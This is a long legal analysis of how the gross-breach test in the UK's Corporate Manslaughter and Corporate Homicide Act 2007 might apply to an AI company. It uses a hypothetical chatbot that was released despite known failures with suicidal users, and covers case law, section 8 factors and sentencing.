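# Gross breach in corporate manslaughter: judging AI companies without settled safety standards

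## The offence of corporate manslaughter and where grossness fits

A company or other organisation commits corporate manslaughter in the United Kingdom when serious failures in the way it runs its activities cause someone's death. Parliament created the offence in the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (the 2007 Act), whose main provisions took effect on 6 April 2008. In Scotland it is called corporate homicide. The organisation's breach of duty must be gross, meaning that its conduct was worse than ordinary carelessness and fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of it. Juries have mostly applied that test to building sites, waste yards and factories, where regulators and trades long ago wrote down how to do the work safely. AI companies have far less written guidance of this kind, so it is harder to say what a jury should measure them against.

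Before the 2007 Act, prosecutors could convict a company of manslaughter only by proving that one senior person, its "controlling mind", was personally guilty of gross negligence. That was difficult in a large firm, where responsibility for safety is spread across many people. Green's *The story of corporate manslaughter* traces the change in the law to a run of disasters in the late 1980s that seemed to result from organisational failures, including the capsize of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise and the King's Cross station fire. The 2007 Act abolished the older offence for companies. Prosecutors can now combine the failings of several people to argue that the organisation as a whole was at fault.

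### What the prosecution must prove

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings criminal cases in England and Wales. Its guidance to prosecutors, the CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter*, divides the offence into five elements:

1. The defendant is an organisation of a kind that the 2007 Act covers.
2. It owed the person who died a relevant duty of care.
3. It breached that duty, and the breach was gross.
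4. The way senior management ran or organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach.
5. The gross breach caused the death or contributed to it.

An AI company could hardly dispute the first element, because the 2007 Act covers any corporation "wherever incorporated". It also covers police forces, many government departments and partnerships that employ people. Jurisdiction depends on where the victim suffered the fatal harm, and the CPS takes this to mean that the place of the breach does not matter. A company could therefore be charged over a decision it made in California if the victim was harmed in the UK. Individuals cannot commit the offence or be accessories to it. Prosecutors who want to pursue a director personally have to charge gross negligence manslaughter, which still applies to individuals, or a health and safety offence.

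A relevant duty of care is one that already exists in the law of negligence, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they carelessly cause. The 2007 Act lists the kinds that count, including the duties of an employer to its workers, of an occupier of premises, and of a supplier of goods or services "whether for consideration or not". That last phrase matters for chatbots because many people use them without paying. The Act also disregards any rule of negligence law that denies a duty to someone who accepted a risk, so the fact that a user clicked through a warning would not by itself show that the company owed no duty.

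The breach need not be the only or main cause of death, but it must have made more than a minimal contribution. The CPS tells prosecutors to take particular care where the allegation is a failure to act, such as failing to protect someone from self-harm. In those cases they must prove that without the gross breach the person would have survived, or at least would not have died at that time or in those circumstances. Four workers died in a dust explosion at a mill run by Wood Treatment Limited, but the judge stopped the manslaughter case because the prosecution could not establish causation, and the Court of Appeal upheld that ruling.

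Senior management means the people who play significant roles in deciding how the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities should run, or in running them. It can include people below the board. The CPS gives the example of a regional manager, who could qualify if the region made up a substantial part of the business. Senior management's contribution to the breach must be more than trivial, but it does not have to be gross on its own, because the jury judges grossness by the failings of the whole organisation.

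The judge decides, as a question of law, whether the organisation owed a duty of care, and makes any findings of fact needed to decide it. (In a manslaughter trial of an individual, the jury decides whether the facts establish a duty.) The jury decides whether the breach was gross. The 2007 Act defines a gross breach as conduct that "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances", and section 8 lists matters for jurors to weigh, beginning with any failure to comply with health and safety legislation.

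The judge still has some control over grossness, and can end a trial when the evidence is too weak for a jury to convict. A judge did this in 2016 in the prosecution of Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust over the death of a woman after a caesarean section. *Criminal Law in Healthcare (Part 1)*, a review of the offence by the barristers Sikand and Briggs, reports that the judge found the trust's alleged failings in recruiting and supervising its doctors nowhere near serious enough to be criminal.

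Grossness also helps distinguish corporate manslaughter from the lesser offences that prosecutors often charge alongside it. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer commits an offence if it exposes workers or members of the public to a risk that it could have prevented by reasonably practicable precautions, meaning those whose burden is not grossly disproportionate to the risk. The prosecution need not prove a death or a gross breach, and the employer must show that it could not reasonably have done more. Juries sometimes convict a defendant of this offence but acquit it of manslaughter. In 2017 a jury cleared JTF Wholesale of corporate manslaughter after two men died of Legionnaires' disease linked to a hot tub on display in its warehouse, but the court fined the company £1 million for the health and safety offence. In June 2025, after more than 125 hours of deliberation,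 another jury acquitted North East London NHS Foundation Trust of corporate manslaughter but convicted it of the health and safety offence over the death of a 22-year-old patient of Goodmayes Hospital. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody can tell from such verdicts whether the prosecution failed on grossness or on some other element.

### Penalties and convictions

The only punishment is a fine, with no upper limit. The sentencing guideline gives a range of £180,000 to £20 million, depending on the organisation's size. The law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) notes that the court should consider going outside that range for a very large organisation. Actual fines have been much lower than the top figure. In the 40 cases that Sikand and Briggs compiled up to June 2025, they range from £8,000, for a small road-sweeping company, to £2 million. A court can also order the organisation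 to put right the failings behind the death or to publicise its conviction.

At least 35 organisations had been convicted of corporate manslaughter by August 2026. The exact number is uncertain because the CPS compiles its figures by hand from case files and the published counts differ slightly. The CPS's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists 40 prosecutions from 2011 to 2023, 29 of which ended in guilty verdicts or pleas. A later CPS reply, which the workplace safety magazine Hazards obtained in June 2024, raised this to 43 cases and 32 convictions. Kingsley Napley describes three convictions since then, all on guilty pleas, of a day nursery where a 14-month-old child died, a guttering firm whose engineer was electrocuted, and UK Athletics, the sport's national governing body. However, *Corporate Manslaughter*, a written answer to Parliament by the Attorney General (Hermer,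 2025), gives six convictions for the financial year 2022-23, while the CPS table has only five for 2022 and 2023 combined. Northern Ireland has also had convictions, which the CPS does not handle. Scotland had no recorded prosecutions by early 2025, according to *The impact of the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (Spencer).

Most of the convicted firms do manual or industrial work. Sikand and Briggs find manufacturing and labouring the most common setting, with roofing and waste management also frequent. A few care homes have been convicted, but no NHS trust has. Nearly all the firms are small. In *Fines and prison sentences for health and safety manslaughter offences* (2022), the law firm Bevan Brittan described every company convicted up to then as relatively small. It attributed this largely to the senior management element, which is easier to prove where senior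 managers are close to the work.

A newer law may make large companies easier to prosecute. Since June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has made an organisation guilty when one of its senior managers commits an offence while acting within their authority. Kingsley Napley reads this as a second route to corporate liability, through gross negligence manslaughter committed by a single manager. The courts may have to settle how this fits with the 2007 Act, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter for corporations.

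As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a UK corporate manslaughter charge against an AI company. None appears in the Sikand and Briggs table or among the convictions since, and the latest charges are against organisations in other sectors. Powell reported charges in October against Burdon Grange Care Home and South West Lakes Trust (*Care home and charitable trust charged following deaths of wheelchair-bound residents*). Yakutina reported charges in December against two companies over a collapse that killed four demolition workers in 2016 (*Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*).

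The closest case to one about automation is the conviction of Deco-Pak, a garden supplies company, after a robotic packing arm crushed a man who was cleaning a sensor. Spencer recounts that the company had disabled or bypassed the safety fencing and the automatic cut-off within weeks of installing the line, and that the machine's suppliers had repeatedly warned senior managers. In the case against UK Athletics, a metal cage had fallen and killed a Paralympian, and the CPS noted that following the instructions, or fitting the stabilising base, would have prevented this. In both cases the equipment came with guidance on safe use, and the jury or judge could compare the organisation's conduct with it. A chatbot developer makes the product itself, so there is no supplier's guidance to compare its conduct with.

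### How developers build, test and change a chatbot

A chatbot is a program that uses a large language model to reply to typed or spoken messages. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions are good. They then train it on example conversations and ratings of its answers, so that it becomes helpful and learns to decline some requests. Nobody writes a rule for each situation, so an engineer who wants to know how the model will answer a suicidal user has to test it rather than read the code.

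Developers also put safeguards around the model. They attach standing instructions to every conversation and may run a separate program that scans messages for signs of danger and can block a reply or show a helpline number.

Before release, the developer tests the model and its safeguards together. Software runs thousands of scripted conversations and counts the bad replies. In red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make the system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. The same message can draw a different reply each time, so the tests measure failure rates, which developers can rarely reduce to exactly zero. Long conversations are particularly difficult because everything said so far influences the next reply. A model that responds well to a first message about suicide may respond badly after two hundred messages. Long conversations also take more time and money to test.

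Many large developers publish a safety framework, a document setting out the risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. A developer can release a model to a small share of users first. Because most chatbots run on servers the developer controls, it can change the product for everyone within hours, or go back to the previous version. It can add a new instruction or filter quickly. Retraining the model takes longer, and the developer then has to repeat the tests, since a change that improves one behaviour can make another worse.

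### The example case

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 2 million weekly users in the UK. In a given week, 0.1% of them, or 2,000 people, discuss plans for suicide with it. The company's tests before release showed that the chatbot gave replies that helped with or encouraged the plan in 1% of short conversations on the subject and 12% of long ones. The company could have fixed this by delaying the release by three weeks, but it released the chatbot on schedule. A user in the UK then died by suicide.

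The risk depends on how many of the conversations are long, which is not known. Suppose that each of the 2,000 people has one such conversation a week. The safeguards would fail about 20 times a week if all the conversations are short, 240 times if all are long, and 75 times if a quarter are long. That last rate gives 225 failures over the three weeks that the company saved. These figures are for bad replies, not deaths. Most people who talk about suicide do not go on to die by it, and the tests cannot measure how often a bad reply changes the outcome.

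In a real trial the defence would probably contest every element after the first. The judge would have to decide whether the developer of a chatbot owes its users a duty of care over what it tells them, and the prosecution would have to prove that this user would not have died as and when they did if the company had waited. This example assumes that the prosecution has established the duty, the causal link and the part that senior management played. The jury then only has to decide whether the breach was gross, meaning that releasing the chatbot with a known 12% failure rate in long conversations, to avoid a three-week delay, fell far below what could reasonably be expected of the company.

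## What "far below what can reasonably be expected" means

Section 1(4)(b) of the 2007 Act makes a breach gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected of the organisation in the circumstances". The Act does not define "far below" or describe a reasonable company, but the history of the wording gives some help. Parliament took it from a proposal by the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, and the Commission had borrowed it from the offence of dangerous driving.

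### From "criminal" negligence to "far below"

When the defendant is a person, juries still apply an older test, which the House of Lords settled in *R v Adomako* (1994). Adomako was an anaesthetist who missed the warning signs when a paralysed patient's breathing tube came loose during an eye operation, and the patient died. He accepted that he had been negligent but denied that it was manslaughter. Lord Mackay held that jurors should consider how far the defendant had departed from the proper standard of care, given the risk of death, and whether his conduct was so bad that they judged it criminal. He admitted that this test was somewhat circular, but thought that trying to state more exactly how bad the conduct had to be would achieve only "a spurious precision".

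The Law Commission's *Involuntary Manslaughter* (Law Com No 237, 1996) recommended replacing this test. The Commission had first suggested an offence for conduct "seriously and significantly below" what could reasonably be demanded. Several judges, the CPS and others objected to the wording. Some feared that lawyers would argue about the difference between the two adverbs, and preferred a single word such as "substantially" or "far". The Commission chose "far below", which courts already used in driving cases. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, as amended in 1991, a person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The Commission had found no criticism of how this definition worked in practice.

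The Law Commission's 1996 report on involuntary manslaughter proposed two new offences for individuals, reckless killing and killing by gross carelessness, and a separate offence of corporate killing for companies. The "far below" test applied to gross carelessness and corporate killing. Parliament never enacted the individual offences, so *Adomako* still sets the test for individuals. The 2007 Act adopted the "far below" wording for organisations, and the government meant it to reflect the same threshold as gross negligence manslaughter.

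The comparison with driving is of limited help in judging companies. Most jurors have driven or sat beside a driver, and can picture a competent and careful one. Driving also has a licensing test and the Highway Code. The 2007 Act has no equivalent of the competent and careful driver, such as a competent and careful AI developer, and few jurors will have seen how a company decides when to release a model.

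### The four parts of the phrase

"Far below" sets how serious the fault must be. The Law Commission wanted corporate killing to be a last resort, for cases where existing sanctions such as a health and safety prosecution seemed inadequate. The trial judge in *R v Misra* (Court of Appeal, 2004) told jurors that even very serious mistakes were nowhere near enough for manslaughter, and that the conduct had to be "truly exceptionally bad". That case concerned two doctors, but the law firm Hickman & Rose reports that judges have used the passage about serious mistakes in some recent corporate manslaughter trials.

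How far a company fell below the standard depends on the gap between what it did and what it should have done, not on how far its failure rate was from zero. Releasing a chatbot that fails in 12% of long conversations might be far below the standard if three more weeks of work would have fixed the problem. The same failure rate might be acceptable if no developer knew how to do better and the product had large benefits.

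The words "can reasonably be expected" make the standard objective. A company could sincerely believe its chatbot was safe enough and still fall far below it. Its beliefs can count as evidence, however, because the Court of Appeal said in *Misra* that a defendant's state of mind would often be critical to whether negligence was gross.

What can "reasonably" be expected also depends on the cost of precautions. The Law Commission expected jurors to weigh the likelihood and possible extent of harm against the activity's social usefulness and the cost and practicability of reducing the risk. It cited an Australian case in which a housemaid hurt herself moving a hospital bed with jammed castors. The court found her employer liable, reasoning that a reasonable employer would carry out simple, inexpensive maintenance.

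In the example case, a jury would weigh a three-week delay against about 75 bad replies a week, if a quarter of the conversations are long. The company might say that three weeks is a long time in a competitive market, or that the delay would have kept a useful product from people it helped. But it may have been able to keep conversations about suicide short, by restarting them or passing the user to a helpline. If the chatbot then failed only as often as it did in short conversations, the bad replies would have dropped from 75 to 20 a week without any delay. A jury that heard this would find it harder to accept that the company had to choose between launching on schedule and protecting its users.

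**"Of the organisation"** raises the question of whether a firm's size, resources and expertise change what is expected of it. The student guide *Negligence in criminal liability* notes that in *McCrone v Riding* (1938) a court held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. On that approach, a start-up releasing its first chatbot could not rely on its inexperience. The 2007 Act leaves more room for differences between firms, because its wording refers to the organisation on trial and not to a hypothetical competent one.

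A defendant's expertise should raise the standard it is held to. Under the Law Commission's proposed offence of killing by gross carelessness, the reasonable person would have had any special skill the defendant claimed to have and known any relevant facts the defendant knew. Courts already adjust the standard to the role. In *Misra* the judge told jurors to compare each defendant with a competent and careful senior house officer, a junior grade of hospital doctor, not a consultant. By analogy, jurors could expect more of a developer that employs clinicians and advertises its safety research than of a shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website.

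Lack of money is a weaker argument for the defence. It affects which precautions are practicable, and a small developer cannot run as many simulated conversations as a large one. But a developer that cannot afford to find out whether its product is safe for suicidal users can usually decline to release it, or block conversations about suicide. The Law Commission also doubted that companies deserved the allowances that fairness requires for an individual's limitations, though it was discussing whether a defendant could appreciate a risk, so this supports the point only by analogy. Nearly all the companies convicted so far have been small, so being small is no defence in itself.

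**"In the circumstances"** means that jurors must consider the situation in which the company acted. The Law Commission refused to list the relevant circumstances in legislation, though section 8 of the 2007 Act now lists some. The Commission mentioned the pressures and conditions under which a defendant acted, and said that common practice in an industry could be highly relevant but never conclusive. Courts also take excuses seriously: when the Court of Appeal heard Adomako's case, it quashed the convictions of two other doctors, Prentice and Sullman, because the judge's direction had kept the jury from considering their excuses.

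A rival's launch date is one of an AI company's circumstances, but it is a poor excuse for leaving a known danger in place. The company would have a much better excuse if the new model were replacing an older one that failed in 20% of long conversations, because a three-week delay would have left users with the more dangerous model.

### Whether the risk of death must be serious and obvious

To convict an individual, the prosecution must also prove that the breach created a serious and obvious risk of death, and that the risk was reasonably foreseeable. According to Albion Chambers' *When morality and the law divides*, the Court of Appeal in *R v Broughton* (2020) treated these as separate elements of the offence, alongside the duty, the breach, causation and grossness. A serious risk is much more than minimal or remote, and an obvious one is "present, clear and unambiguous".

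The case of the optometrist Honey Rose shows how much this can matter. In February 2012 she gave a seven-year-old boy a routine eye test and recorded no concerns (*Honey Maria Rose v R*, Court of Appeal, 2017). Photographs taken that day showed a swollen optic nerve, which any competent optometrist would have referred urgently. Five months later the boy died from a build-up of fluid in the brain, which surgeons could have treated. The prosecution argued that Rose would have seen the danger if she had examined the backs of his eyes properly.

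A jury convicted the optometrist Honey Rose of manslaughter, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. It held that jurors must judge the risk by what a reasonable person would have known at the moment of the breach, excluding anything the missed examination would have revealed. Sir Brian Leveson, quoted in the Association of Optometrists' *Appeal court quashes conviction of optometrist Honey Rose* (2017), warned that the opposite rule would make professionals guilty of manslaughter for omitting routine tests when nothing had pointed to a risk of death.

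Failing to look at an obvious danger is no defence. In *Winterton v R* (2018) a trench two metres deep, with vertical and unsupported sides, collapsed and killed a labourer. The site manager argued that under *Rose* he was guilty only if he had seen the trench in that state. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the manager was responsible for safety and visited the site daily, and it "was or should have been apparent to anybody" that the trench was bound to collapse sooner or later.

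The defendant also need not know that the particular victim was vulnerable. The Court of Appeal considered this in the case of Mohammed Kuddus, who was convicted after a takeaway customer with a nut allergy died. Ison Harrison's *Court of Appeal overturns manslaughter conviction in takeaway case* explains that a serious and obvious risk to a class of people, such as those with nut allergies, is enough. Kuddus won his appeal because nobody had told him that the customer had declared an allergy. Similarly, a chatbot company that knew its product endangered suicidal users as a group would not need to know who the victim was.

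*Broughton* also shows that proving a serious risk of death is not enough to prove causation, which can be hard to establish. Louella Fletcher-Michie died at a music festival after taking a drug that Broughton had given her, and he failed to get help in time. An expert put her chance of survival at 90% if she had received medical help at 9.10 pm. 2 Hare Court (2020), a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the court thought this left a realistic possibility that she would have died anyway.

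The requirement of a serious and obvious risk probably does not carry over to companies as a separate element. The Law Commission deliberately left it out of its corporate offence, reasoning that no human being could be in a corporation's position, so it made no sense to consider what would have been obvious to such a person. The law firm CMS, in its *Response to 'Reforming the law on involuntary manslaughter'*, urged the government to keep an obvious risk of death or serious injury in the corporate offence, for consistency with the individual offences, but Parliament passed the 2007 Act without it.

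However, if the 2007 Act and the common law share a threshold, it would be odd to convict a company for a risk too slight to make an individual guilty. The direction in *Misra* also referred to indifference to an obviously serious risk to life, so a judge who gave the full direction in a corporate trial would restore the requirement in practice. The best reading is probably that the prosecution does not have to prove such a risk separately, but that jurors will rarely find conduct far below the standard without one. The Law Commission expected jurors to ask whether the risk was, or should have been, obvious to the people responsible for safety.

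This would matter most for a company that released a chatbot without testing it. Under *Rose*, an individual engineer could argue that the results of tests nobody ran do not count against him. But the company's failure to test could itself be the conduct that fell far below the standard, if what developers already knew about chatbots and suicide made testing necessary. The company in the example case did test, so it could not rely on ignorance. It would have to argue that a bad reply is not the same as a risk of death, which is difficult when the people receiving the replies are discussing plans to kill themselves.

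### Circularity and fair warning

Critics have made two objections to judging manslaughter by how bad the negligence was. The charge of circularity runs as follows:

1. Jurors may convict only if the negligence was gross.
2. Negligence is gross, under *Adomako*, if jurors think it bad enough to be criminal.
3. Whether conduct is criminal depends on the definition of the offence, which is what the jurors are trying to apply.
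4. The definition therefore gives them nothing to decide by except their own opinion of what the law should punish.

The complaint about fair warning starts from a principle in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars punishment for conduct that was not an offence when it happened:

1. People must be able to find out, before they act, what the criminal law forbids.
2. Whether negligence is gross depends on the judgment of a jury that has not yet met and will never give reasons.
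3. Two juries could reach different verdicts on nearly identical facts.
4. So a person cannot know in advance where the line is, and a conviction punishes them without fair warning.

The Court of Appeal answered both objections in *Misra*. Two junior doctors, Misra and Srivastava, had cared for a healthy 31-year-old man after routine knee surgery. He developed a severe infection, with a high temperature, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. Blood results on the hospital computer indicated possible infection, but neither doctor looked at them, and the man died. The jury convicted both doctors, and on appeal their lawyers relied on the Law Commission's criticisms of *Adomako*.

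The court said that jurors decide only whether the negligence was gross. If it was, it is "consequently criminal", and they don't decide separately whether it was a crime. Judges mention crime to stop jurors from convicting for ordinary carelessness. The court also said that the law needs "sufficient rather than absolute certainty" to give fair warning. It distinguished uncertainty about the ingredients of an offence, which can be unacceptable, from uncertainty about how a jury will apply them. Juries make similar judgments when they decide whether people acted dishonestly, defended themselves reasonably or drove far below the standard of a careful driver.

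This deals with the objection that jurors invent the law, but they must still judge seriousness by their own sense of what deserves a conviction. The 2007 Act avoids the circularity more directly because its definition does not contain the word "criminal". A judge who told jurors in a corporate trial that the conduct must be bad enough to be a crime would partly restore the circularity. The Law Commission admitted that "far below" would also leave much to juries' judgment and might produce inconsistent verdicts, but it saw no way to avoid this without a definition too rigid to work.

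The court's answer on fair warning is less convincing where no written standard exists. The doctors in *Misra* belonged to a profession that largely agreed on how to recognise an infection. A microbiologist testified that he would have considered failing a third- or fourth-year medical student who missed it. The trench in *Winterton* was 60 centimetres wide at the bottom, and a civil engineer could tell the jury that it should have been 4.6 metres wide at the top. Even without a written rule, most people share some idea of honesty and self-defence. But a chatbot developer could learn all the ingredients of the offence from the 2007 Act and still not know whether a failure rate of 3% in long conversations was acceptable.

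Yet even without a code, the facts can give a defendant fair warning. Hongchi Xiao ran workshops in a slapping and stretching therapy that he promoted as a treatment for diabetes. In 2015 a six-year-old diabetic boy died after his parents stopped his insulin while attending one in Australia. The following year Danielle Carr-Gomm, aged 71, stopped taking her insulin at a workshop in Bulgaria and became extremely ill, but recovered after she resumed it. Three months later she stopped again at his workshop in Wiltshire, and died. A jury convicted Xiao of gross negligence manslaughter, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in *Hongchi Xiao v R* (2026). The appeal concerned the judge's comments on a waiver and on a witness, not whether the negligence was gross. But the trial did not depend on an agreed standard for slapping therapy. A consultant testified that, the day before Carr-Gomm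 died, someone with no medical training would have seen that she was seriously ill, and Xiao knew what had happened at the earlier workshops.

The company in the example case had a warning of this kind in its own test results, and it knew it could fix the problem in three weeks. A lawyer could have told it that releasing the chatbot anyway was legally risky, even if no regulator had set a maximum failure rate. The objection would be much stronger if a year's delay would have cut the failure rate only from 12% to 10%. Reasonable people could then disagree about whether to wait, and the company would have no published standard to follow. The word "far" gives it some protection, since a close decision should not lead to a conviction. But if jurors have no agreed starting point, they may also disagree about which decisions are close.

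### How courts grade the shortfall after a conviction

Jurors never explain how far below the standard they thought a company fell, but a judge has to grade its fault when setting the fine. The Sentencing Council's corporate manslaughter guideline, in force since February 2016, directs judges in England and Wales to consider:

- how foreseeable serious injury was
- how far short of the appropriate standard the organisation fell
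- how common that kind of breach was within the organisation
- whether more than one person died, or there was a high risk of further deaths or serious injury

Ignoring warnings or near misses suggests that the injury was more foreseeable. Departures from recognised industry standards, or poor training, supervision and reporting, may show that the organisation fell further below what could reasonably be expected. The judge then places the case in category A if harm or culpability is higher, and otherwise in category B.

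The organisation's size affects the fine much more than the category does. If turnover is at least £50 million, the starting point is £7.5 million in category A and £5 million in category B. If turnover is no more than £2 million, the figures are £450,000 and £300,000. The starting point is therefore 50% higher in category A than in B, but nearly 17 times higher for the largest organisations than for the smallest. A court can take account of a small company's limited means when it sets the fine, without holding the company to a lower standard of safety.

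In the example case, the test results would count heavily against the company because they made the harm foreseeable. The prosecution could also argue that the risk of further deaths was high, because 2,000 users a week were discussing suicide plans. The guideline treats cutting costs at the expense of safety as an aggravating factor, and the judge might regard avoiding a three-week delay in the same way. The judge would find it harder to decide how far short of the "appropriate standard" the company fell. Without a recognised standard for chatbots, the judge would have to rely mainly on the warnings the company had and the precautions it rejected.

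## What section 8 tells a jury to consider

When the government consulted on corporate manslaughter in 2000, some respondents complained that "falling far below" was too unclear. The Home Office (2005) answered them in *Corporate Manslaughter: The Government's Draft Bill for Reform* with a list of matters for jurors to consider. A revised version of that list became section 8 of the 2007 Act. The Home Office expected the list's links to health and safety law to clarify the standards by which jurors would judge a company. That works well for a building firm, but an AI company may not have broken any health and safety law.

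Section 8 of the 2007 Act applies once the judge has found that the organisation owed the victim a duty of care. It requires jurors to consider one matter and lets them decide whether to consider the others.

| Matter | Must or may | Does it depend on a breach of health and safety legislation? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to comply with health and safety legislation, how serious it was and how much risk of death it posed | Must | Yes |
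| Attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices that encouraged or tolerated the failure | May | Yes |
| Health and safety guidance | May | No |
| Anything else the jury considers relevant | May | No |

The prosecution does not have to prove any of these factors. While the bill was being prepared, the government explained that they were meant to help jurors and were not conditions for a conviction. A jury can therefore convict a company that broke no health and safety legislation, if other evidence shows that its conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. It can also acquit a company that did break the legislation, as the JTF Wholesale jury did.

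### Health and safety legislation

Jurors must consider any failure to obey health and safety legislation that "relates to the alleged breach", meaning the breach of the duty of care owed to the person who died. If a chatbot developer had ignored the fire regulations at its offices, that would have no bearing on a case about a user's suicide.

If jurors find a relevant failure, they must consider how serious it was and how much of a risk of death it posed. These can differ. A firm that never wrote down its risk assessments might seriously breach the rules but pose little danger, because it took the right precautions anyway. Another firm might put a worker's life at risk by removing the guard from a machine for a single afternoon.

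Section 25 defines health and safety legislation as "any statutory provision dealing with health and safety matters", and gives the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and the equivalent Northern Ireland order as examples. A statutory provision is one "contained in, or in an instrument made under, any Act", and the definition extends to Acts of the Scottish Parliament and Northern Ireland legislation. Regulations that ministers make under an Act therefore count, but foreign statutes and a company's voluntary promises to the government do not.

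In an AI case, lawyers would probably argue about the words "dealing with health and safety matters". Two House of Commons committees that examined the draft bill wanted to add "or any relevant legislation" so that jurors could consider breaches of a wider range of laws. The government thought this unnecessary because its wording already covered all legislation governing health and safety, including the rules on food safety and working time. The government's view supports a broad reading, under which a statute can qualify without being mainly about dangerous workplaces.

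A defendant could reply that Parliament amended section 25 in 2014 to mention the health and safety provisions of a new law on nuclear regulation, and that it would not have needed to if the definition already covered every law that protects people from danger. But the amendment only added to a list of examples, and Parliament may have wanted to avoid doubt. The broad reading seems better, though it does not settle whether the 1974 Act applies to a chatbot that someone uses at home.

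### Guidance and who issues it

Section 8(5) sets three conditions for health and safety guidance:

- The document must be a "code, guidance, manual or similar publication".
- It must be "concerned with health and safety matters".
- Its issuer must be "an authority responsible for the enforcement of any health and safety legislation", whether it acts "under a statutory provision or otherwise".

Whether a document counts therefore depends on who issued it as well as what it says. If a trade association of AI developers and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main regulator of workplace safety, published identical advice on testing chatbots, only the HSE's version would be health and safety guidance under the 2007 Act. Local councils enforce the 1974 Act in many shops and offices, so a council leaflet could also qualify. A technical standard written by industry engineers could not, and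 neither could a developer's own safety framework. The status of Ofcom's codes depends on whether the Online Safety Act is itself health and safety legislation.

The body that issues the guidance must enforce some health and safety legislation, but that legislation need not apply to the defendant. The HSE could therefore issue guidance on chatbots and suicide that counted under section 8 even if it had no power to prosecute a chatbot developer.

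The definition has limited importance because jurors may also consider documents that fall outside it. An expert witness could explain the trade association's advice, and jurors could give it as much weight as the HSE's. But Parliament has named official guidance as something jurors may use, so the defence would find it harder to argue that such guidance was irrelevant.

Under the 2005 draft, jurors would have had to consider breaches of guidance as well as legislation. Critics objected. The government thought they had misunderstood the draft, but accepted that their worries could make organisations excessively cautious, so it made considering guidance optional. In its Explanatory Notes to the 2007 Act, the government gave a different reason, that guidance is not an authoritative statement of what the law requires.

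Under section 8(3)(b), jurors may consider guidance even if there was no breach of health and safety duties, because the guidance only has to relate to the alleged breach of the duty of care. The Explanatory Notes describe a narrower use, which is to help judge how serious a breach of health and safety duties was once the prosecution has established one, but the notes cannot override the wording of the Act. If the HSE did publish guidance on chatbots, jurors could use it even in a case where no health and safety statute applied.

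### Company culture

Section 8(3)(a) allows jurors to consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices within the organisation" that were likely to have encouraged a failure or produced tolerance of it. For example, a haulage firm might pay its drivers per delivery and never check whether they took their legal rest breaks. Even if nobody told the drivers to break the rules, the pay system would make it likely that they would.

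The idea of considering a company's culture came from Australian law, where culture is one of several grounds for holding a company criminally responsible. The Commons committees suggested that jurors could consider whether a culture had "encouraged, tolerated or led to" the management failure behind a death. The government was interested but did not want the whole offence to depend on culture. It thought the concept might mean little in some small organisations and might not cover senior managers who deliberately took inappropriate risks.

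The committees had referred to a culture that encouraged a *management failure*. The 2007 Act refers to a culture that encouraged "any such failure as is mentioned in subsection (2)", meaning a failure to comply with health and safety legislation. This causes a problem in industries that such legislation may not cover:

1. Jurors may use section 8(3)(a) only to consider a culture that was likely to encourage or excuse a breach of health and safety legislation.
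2. If no such legislation applied to the way a company tested and released its chatbot, the company cannot have breached it.
3. There was then no relevant failure for the company's culture to encourage or excuse.
4. Jurors can consider the culture only under section 8(4), which leaves them free to consider "any other matters they consider relevant".

Suppose managers in the example case had routinely overruled testers who asked for more time. If the company had breached health and safety legislation, the prosecution could point to a provision that specifically mentions this kind of evidence. Otherwise, it would have to persuade the judge that the evidence was relevant to whether the company's conduct fell far below the standard.

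Section 8(4) probably lets jurors consider a company's culture even if the company breached no health and safety legislation. The defence might object that Parliament confined the culture factor in section 8(3)(a) to breaches of that legislation, and that this limit would be pointless if jurors could consider culture in every case. But section 8(4) provides that nothing in section 8 prevents jurors from considering other relevant matters, so the limit cannot stop them. The way a company treats warnings is plainly relevant to how badly it managed a risk.

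### What is lost without a breach of legislation

If the prosecution cannot show a breach of health and safety legislation, it loses more than the culture factor. Section 8(2) still requires jurors to consider whether there was a breach, but they must consider its seriousness and the risk of death it posed only if they find one. The defence could then point out that there was nothing against the company on the only matter Parliament required jurors to consider.

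The prosecution also loses a standard set before the death. When a company has broken a statutory duty, jurors know that Parliament or a minister had already required it to act differently, and the company will find it hard to complain that it had no fair warning. Without such a duty, the prosecution has to establish what a reasonable company would have done, usually through experts, and the defence can call its own experts to disagree.

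The "far below" test does not change. In the example case, the prosecution could still use the test results and the decision not to delay. It would have difficulty showing how bad that decision was, because section 8 would let jurors consider the evidence but give them little help in weighing it.

### The factors that Parliament dropped

The 2005 draft bill contained other factors that would seem to suit an AI case. If jurors found that an organisation had failed to comply with health and safety legislation or guidance, they would have had to consider how serious the failure was and whether senior managers:

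- knew, or ought to have known, that the organisation was failing to comply
- were aware, or ought to have been aware, of the risk of death or serious harm
- sought to make the organisation profit from the failure.

The Home Office's examples of evidence that managers were aware of a problem included warnings from a regulator, previous convictions, and formal notices ordering a firm to fix a breach or stop a dangerous activity. The profit factor was about motive, and the amount of profit the company actually made would matter only at sentencing.

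The Home Affairs Committee and the Work and Pensions Committee, which jointly examined the draft bill, opposed these factors. They disliked the draft's general focus on senior managers because lawyers would argue about who counted as one and organisations might respond by giving safety a lower priority. They recommended that jurors not have to consider a factor that referred to senior managers. If the government kept the factor, they wanted it to mention only a risk of death, since including serious harm would be inconsistent with the existing law of gross negligence manslaughter. They were also not convinced that an attempt to profit helped to show that a breach was gross, and thought judges should consider it when sentencing.

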